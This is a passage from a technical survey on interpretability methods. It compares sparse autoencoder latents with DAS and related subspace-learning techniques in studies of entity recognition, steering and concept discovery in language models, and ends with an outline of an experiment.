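Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at finding unlabelled concepts. They sort earlier results by whether the concept is an input or an output of the task. Detecting names of basketball players and making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge both take a known concept as input, and simpler methods have mostly done better at such tasks. In an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the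 model's own hidden vectors. Concepts are the output when the task is to find which ones in a headline predict how many readers engage with it. SAE latents led to more statistically significant hypotheses on that task than topic models or prompting a language model did.

One example is relevant to the carried digit, which no method in MIB located well. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to study a model as it computed 36 + 59. They found one latent for a units digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, which together give 95. Searching such a model for a carry with DAS would give a low score without showing what the model does instead.

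A latent that is too inaccurate to use as a detector can still be useful for discovery. A "Europe" latent that fails to fire on French cities can still suggest that the model represents Europe, and researchers can then label the data for that concept directly instead of relying on the latent. Those labels are enough to test a claim about headlines, but researchers still need an intervention to test a claim about a network. Because SAEs miss many rare features, a concept's absence from the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it. Peng and colleagues concede that their division isn't strict, and that researchers who care mainly about steering may find it of little use.

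### Whether the model knows an entity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used public SAEs to study why models invent facts about some people and things and decline to answer about others. They searched for a latent that signals whether the model recognises an entity:

1. They asked Gemma 2 for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, with prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest.
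2. They recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name.
3. They gave each latent a separation score, the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known entities that do. For latents that signal known entities, they reversed the subtraction.
4. They took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and picked the latent with the highest such minimum from any layer.

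The last step favours general latents. For example, a latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on everything. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best latents appeared from about layer 9. The top "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" latent on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latents were active more often on these titles, and the "known" latents less often.

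They then steered the chat version of the model, adding a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The test used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model already refused to answer:

| Intervention | Effect on refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Add the "unknown" direction | Almost 100% for every entity type |
| Add the "known" direction | Slightly fewer than before |
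| Remove the "unknown" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream | Far fewer than before |

The effects also appeared in individual answers. The model declined to say where LeBron James was born when the "unknown" direction was added. It had refused to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but gave him a birth date of 1 August 1994 when the "known" direction was added.

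Steering at this strength changes the hidden vector drastically, by about twice its own length. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Removing the direction is a more convincing intervention because it doesn't require such an extreme value. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The mechanism seems to partly involve the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The model may therefore decline to answer partly because these heads retrieve less.

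This study was partly supervised. The researchers suspected that such a signal existed and labelled entities as known or unknown to find it. A probe could have used the same labels. DAS would have been harder to apply to the base model, on which the SAEs were trained, because that model hadn't yet been trained to refuse such questions. Without refusals, it isn't obvious which change in the output to train DAS to produce.

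The dictionary contributed more in a second search, for latents that differ between right and wrong answers. In a smaller chat model, the best latent separated right from wrong answers with an area under the curve of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary text, the same latent activates on sentences such as one about a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Labels for right and wrong answers would not have revealed this link to undisclosed information. But Ferrando and colleagues did not measure isolation as RAVEL does, so we don't know what else these latents change.

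### Latents that fire together

A single latent often holds only part of a concept, so researchers have also looked for groups of latents. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such groups from a handful of prompts to Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they kept the five most active latents at every token and layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, and discarded latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They treated the remaining connected groups as candidate modules.

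Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect when their latents were set to zero. For questions about the capital, currency and language of ten countries, Deng and colleagues found one module per country and one per attribute. To steer the answer, they switched off the module for the country or attribute in the prompt and amplified the module for another. Replacing the China module with the Nigeria module changed "Beijing" to "Abuja", and also replacing the capital module with the language module gave "English".

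| What they changed | Success with modules | Success with the strongest single latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Attribute asked about | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

They steered on prompts worded differently from those that produced the modules, but with the same ten countries. Removing country-task modules left accuracy at or near 100% on most other country questions and at 93% on a translation task. The approach worked much less well on verb transformations, such as past tense or antonym, succeeding 48% of the time at changing the verb and 23% at changing the transformation.

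The modules separate the country from the attribute the prompt asks about, but not a country's attributes from one another. Replacing China with Nigeria is supposed to change the capital, currency and language together, and copying the whole hidden vector for "Nigeria" might have much the same effect. Deng and colleagues did not compare their modules with DAS.

They also chose the modules partly by hand. The automatic descriptions of latents were little help, since none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For the country task, they removed candidate modules one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the answer most fittingly, such as to the capital of another country. Although the grouping needed no labels, the selection relied on a person who knew what the modules were supposed to do.

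### Subspaces from hidden vectors alone

Between SAEs and DAS lie methods that use more structure than an SAE but less supervision than a full set of counterfactual labels.

| Method | What training needs | What it learns | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | Hidden vectors | A division of the space into subspaces | Principal components, clusters of SAE latents |
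| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts, without labels for what differs | Directions for the concepts that vary | SAEs, linear probes |
| Behaviour-based discovery | Classes of model behaviour | A few coordinates that account for the behaviour | SAEs, other autoencoders |
| AlignSAE | A concept label and an answer for each example | An SAE with one reserved latent per concept | SAEs, linear probes |

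None of the studies behind these methods compares them with DAS, so the studies can show an improvement over SAEs but not how much of the gap to DAS that improvement closes.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduced neighbour distance minimisation, which starts from the observation that many concepts exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't be "a", and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob. As in the earlier example with France, Japan and Kenya, a network can pack such alternatives into one small subspace. Concepts that vary independently interfere less if they occupy perpendicular subspaces.

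The method rotates the hidden vectors and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise

Loss = average over vectors of Σ (distance to the nearest other vector within each block)

The two-neuron network from the start shows why this can work. Its vectors for the four combinations of continent and language are (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41), (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0). Suppose each block has one coordinate. If the blocks are the two neurons, the first neuron takes the values 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. Two cities share a value, and the other two are each 1.41 from their nearest neighbour, so the average distance is 0.71. The second neuron has the same average, and the two add up to a loss of 1.41. If the blocks are continent and language, every city shares each of its values with another city, so the loss is zero. The only other rotations that reach zero swap or reverse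 these two axes. On the same four cities, an SAE's sparsity penalty favoured one latent per combination.

Huang and Hahn choose the block sizes during training. They start with small, equal blocks and estimate the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one block carries about the other. They merge any pair above a threshold and continue training. A city's country and continent would therefore probably end up in the same subspace. The method has no proof of recovery. Its justification is that rotating the vectors can't change their total entropy, so reducing the entropy within blocks makes the blocks more independent. For a round Gaussian cloud, such as the one for altitude and population, every rotation would give the same loss.

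In toy networks with known groups of features, the method found subspaces close to the correct ones. In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on earlier circuit analyses, four on indirect object identification and one on comparing years. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and near 1 when a single subspace accounts for almost all of the total effect.

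The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. These figures use the settings that did best on the same tests. The SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests before Huang and Hahn adjusted for the subspaces' size and variance. More importantly, concentrating a concept's effect in one subspace doesn't isolate the concept, since a subspace can produce all of the effect of a name's position while also holding the name.

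An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to testing isolation. The prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for his field, so the model could follow either the prompt or its stored knowledge. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removed the stored knowledge, while replacing only the first broke the link to the false statement. The model followed the original prompt about 60% of the time. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompt with both names replaced raised this to 100%, but swapping it in from the prompt with only the first replaced had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. Principal components and the other unsupervised baselines mostly affected the use of the prompt and of stored knowledge together.

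### Pairs of texts with unknown differences

Sparse shift autoencoders, which already appeared in the steering experiments on sentiment and science, need pairs of texts but no description of how the texts differ. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which share two of their five concepts. The autoencoder subtracts one hidden vector from the other and reconstructs the difference δ from a short code *r*(δ):

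minimise the average of ‖δ − decoder(*r*(δ))‖², with the average of Σ |*rᵢ*(δ)| at most β

The subtraction cancels whatever both texts share, so the code only has to represent what changed. The limit β forces the code to represent each change with few concepts.

Joshi and colleagues prove that an idealised version, which counts the active entries and is given the average number of concepts that change, recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale. The proof requires that the concepts have linear representations and that the directions of those that vary are linearly independent. For any two varying concepts, the first must also change in some pair where the second stays fixed, and vice versa. Continent and language can meet this condition, but country and continent can't, because a city's continent never changes while its country stays the same. The guarantee therefore doesn't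 cover one of the hardest cases for SAEs.

The table shows how well the learned coordinates correlated with the labelled concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
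| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large gain is on correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. On the last three datasets, whose text is more natural, labels still helped more than the new objective. A direction for translating English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, so it wasn't specific to the training vocabulary.

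Most of these results concern the model's last layer. A method can also recover directions well without separating their effects. In Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments, sparse shift autoencoders were less selective than TopK SAEs in both models and at both levels of correlation.

### Labels for behaviour

Sometimes a researcher knows which behaviour to explain but not which concepts produce it. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues imagine a model that predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model is likely to answer "yes" for lawyers and unlikely to do so for painters. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it is more likely to answer "yes" for men. Sorting the answers by the probability of "yes" gives four classes of behaviour, and the method must identify occupation and gender as the concepts that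 produce them.

The method compresses the model's hidden vector to a few coordinates, using two training terms. The first makes the coordinates predict the class. The second learns a shift along a single coordinate for each pair of classes, and requires the shift to turn at least some examples of one class into examples of the other. A male and a female accountant belong to different classes but may differ only in gender, so this pair of classes should give gender its own coordinate.

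Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if the classes depend log-linearly on the concepts and, for each concept, there are two classes whose only necessary difference is that concept. If men and women always got the same answers, the method couldn't find gender, but there would be no reason to find it, since the behaviour wouldn't depend on it.

With real biographies and Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, which measures whether each coordinate tracks only one concept. The two SAE latents that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.49. Using the true labels to choose one latent for gender and one for occupation raised the SAE score to 0.76. The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because two latents can't represent a concept spread over ten. Goyal and colleagues also simulated the behaviour, constructing it to fit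 their assumption.

They also applied the method to Llama's real refusals, sorting prompts into three classes by the probability of refusal. Harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts separated along two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They did not intervene on either axis, so this interpretation is still a hypothesis, like those an SAE might yield, although they considered far fewer candidates to reach it.

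Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the whole causal model, including how its variables affect one another. To make the answer unique, they assume that each variable has at least one neuron that feeds only into it and one that depends only on it. In simulated systems built to satisfy this assumption, with at least partly linear mechanisms, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The neural networks they tested decided whether a number is divisible by 6 and had 96 hidden neurons, far fewer than a single layer of Gemma-2 2B.

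### Tying latents to labelled concepts

AlignSAE comes closest to ordinary supervision. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train an SAE by reconstruction, then continue training with one reserved latent, or slot, for each concept on a list. The second stage keeps the reconstruction and sparsity terms and adds three more:

- an alignment term, which rewards the labelled concept's slot for being the most active slot;
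- a decorrelation term, which penalises correlations between the slots and the thousands of free latents;
- a value term, which trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the slots alone.

The method was tested on GPT-2, fine-tuned on 1,000 invented biographies. The concepts were six relations that a question can ask about, such as a person's university or date of birth. In layer 6, the slot for the right relation was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. The test of control was to add the direction of a different slot. For example, adding the university slot's direction should make the model answer a question about someone's birth date with that person's university.

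At the best strength, this worked in 84.7% of cases in layer 6, although the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. Success fell to 54% at half that strength and to 23% at five times that strength. In about three quarters of the failures at the best strength, the answer was wrong but still of the right kind, such as a different university.

The decorrelation term was essential for swaps. Without it, the slots still identified the relation in 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, but swaps succeeded less than 5% of the time, presumably because the free latents were carrying the part of the signal that the model uses. Adding the term closed most of this familiar gap between reading a concept and controlling it, without any counterfactual labels.

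On questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", AlignSAE had about four times the swap success of an ordinary SAE and also beat a linear probe. However, it isn't guaranteed to recover the network's own variables. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from training and may not reflect how the model organises them. Someone must also list the relations first, so the slots can't reveal a relation nobody thought of, though the free latents might.

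### From a candidate latent to a tested subspace

Researchers can also use a dictionary to propose a concept and DAS to test it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) follows a similar process, but uses a simpler surrogate analysis of the model instead of a dictionary to propose concepts. That analysis suggested that models compare quantities using separate cues for numbers and units. The paper then used DAS to test whether hidden vectors carry these cues and whether they affect the answer.

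To do this for entity recognition, the concept behind Ferrando and colleagues' latents, we would first collect questions that the chat model answers and questions that it refuses, and list the latents whose activations differ most between the two groups. Reading other texts that activate these latents might suggest that the model fails to recognise the entity, or that it reacts to an unusual spelling or a request for personal details. We would then label a new set of questions for each explanation and drop any explanation that doesn't predict refusals.

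The counterfactual pairs have to distinguish the explanations that remain. Take "Where was the player LeBron James born?" as the base, which the model answers with "Akron, Ohio". We copy the proposed feature from the last token of another name:

| Name in the source | Expected answer | What the pair tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson Brown, an invented player | A refusal | Whether the feature carries recognition |
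| Michael Jordan | Akron, Ohio | Whether it also carries the player's identity |
| Giannis Antetokounmpo, if the model knows him | Akron, Ohio | Whether it responds to unusual spelling |
| An invented city | A refusal | Whether it works across entity types |

The model sometimes makes up an answer about an invented name, so the sources with invented names should be ones it refuses to answer about. If the swap should change the answer for half of the pairs and not for the other half, a method that swaps nothing scores 50%.

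Next, we would fit a subspace with DAS, including the pairs where nothing should change in the training data. Based on the latents, we would start with a single dimension near layer 9, but we would also search other layers and positions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate intervention at every layer and every position in its sentence templates. We would also swap the original latent, a set of neurons and the whole vector on the same pairs to see whether the fitted subspace adds anything.

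We would hold out whole entity types, fitting the subspace on players and cities and testing it on films and songs. A subspace that only encoded the names of players should then fail. If accuracy is middling, we could group the inputs by which swaps succeed, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* did for its logic task, and look for a variable missing from the hypothesis.

Finally, we would check whether the swap changes concepts that the training pairs did not protect. It shouldn't change the language of the answer, the answer to a question about an entity's type, or refusals that have nothing to do with missing knowledge. For example, if someone asks how to break into Wilson Brown's house, the model should still refuse after we copy in the value for LeBron James. If it starts to help, the subspace carries something closer to a general tendency to refuse, and we would need new pairs that separate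 this tendency from recognition before fitting the subspace again.
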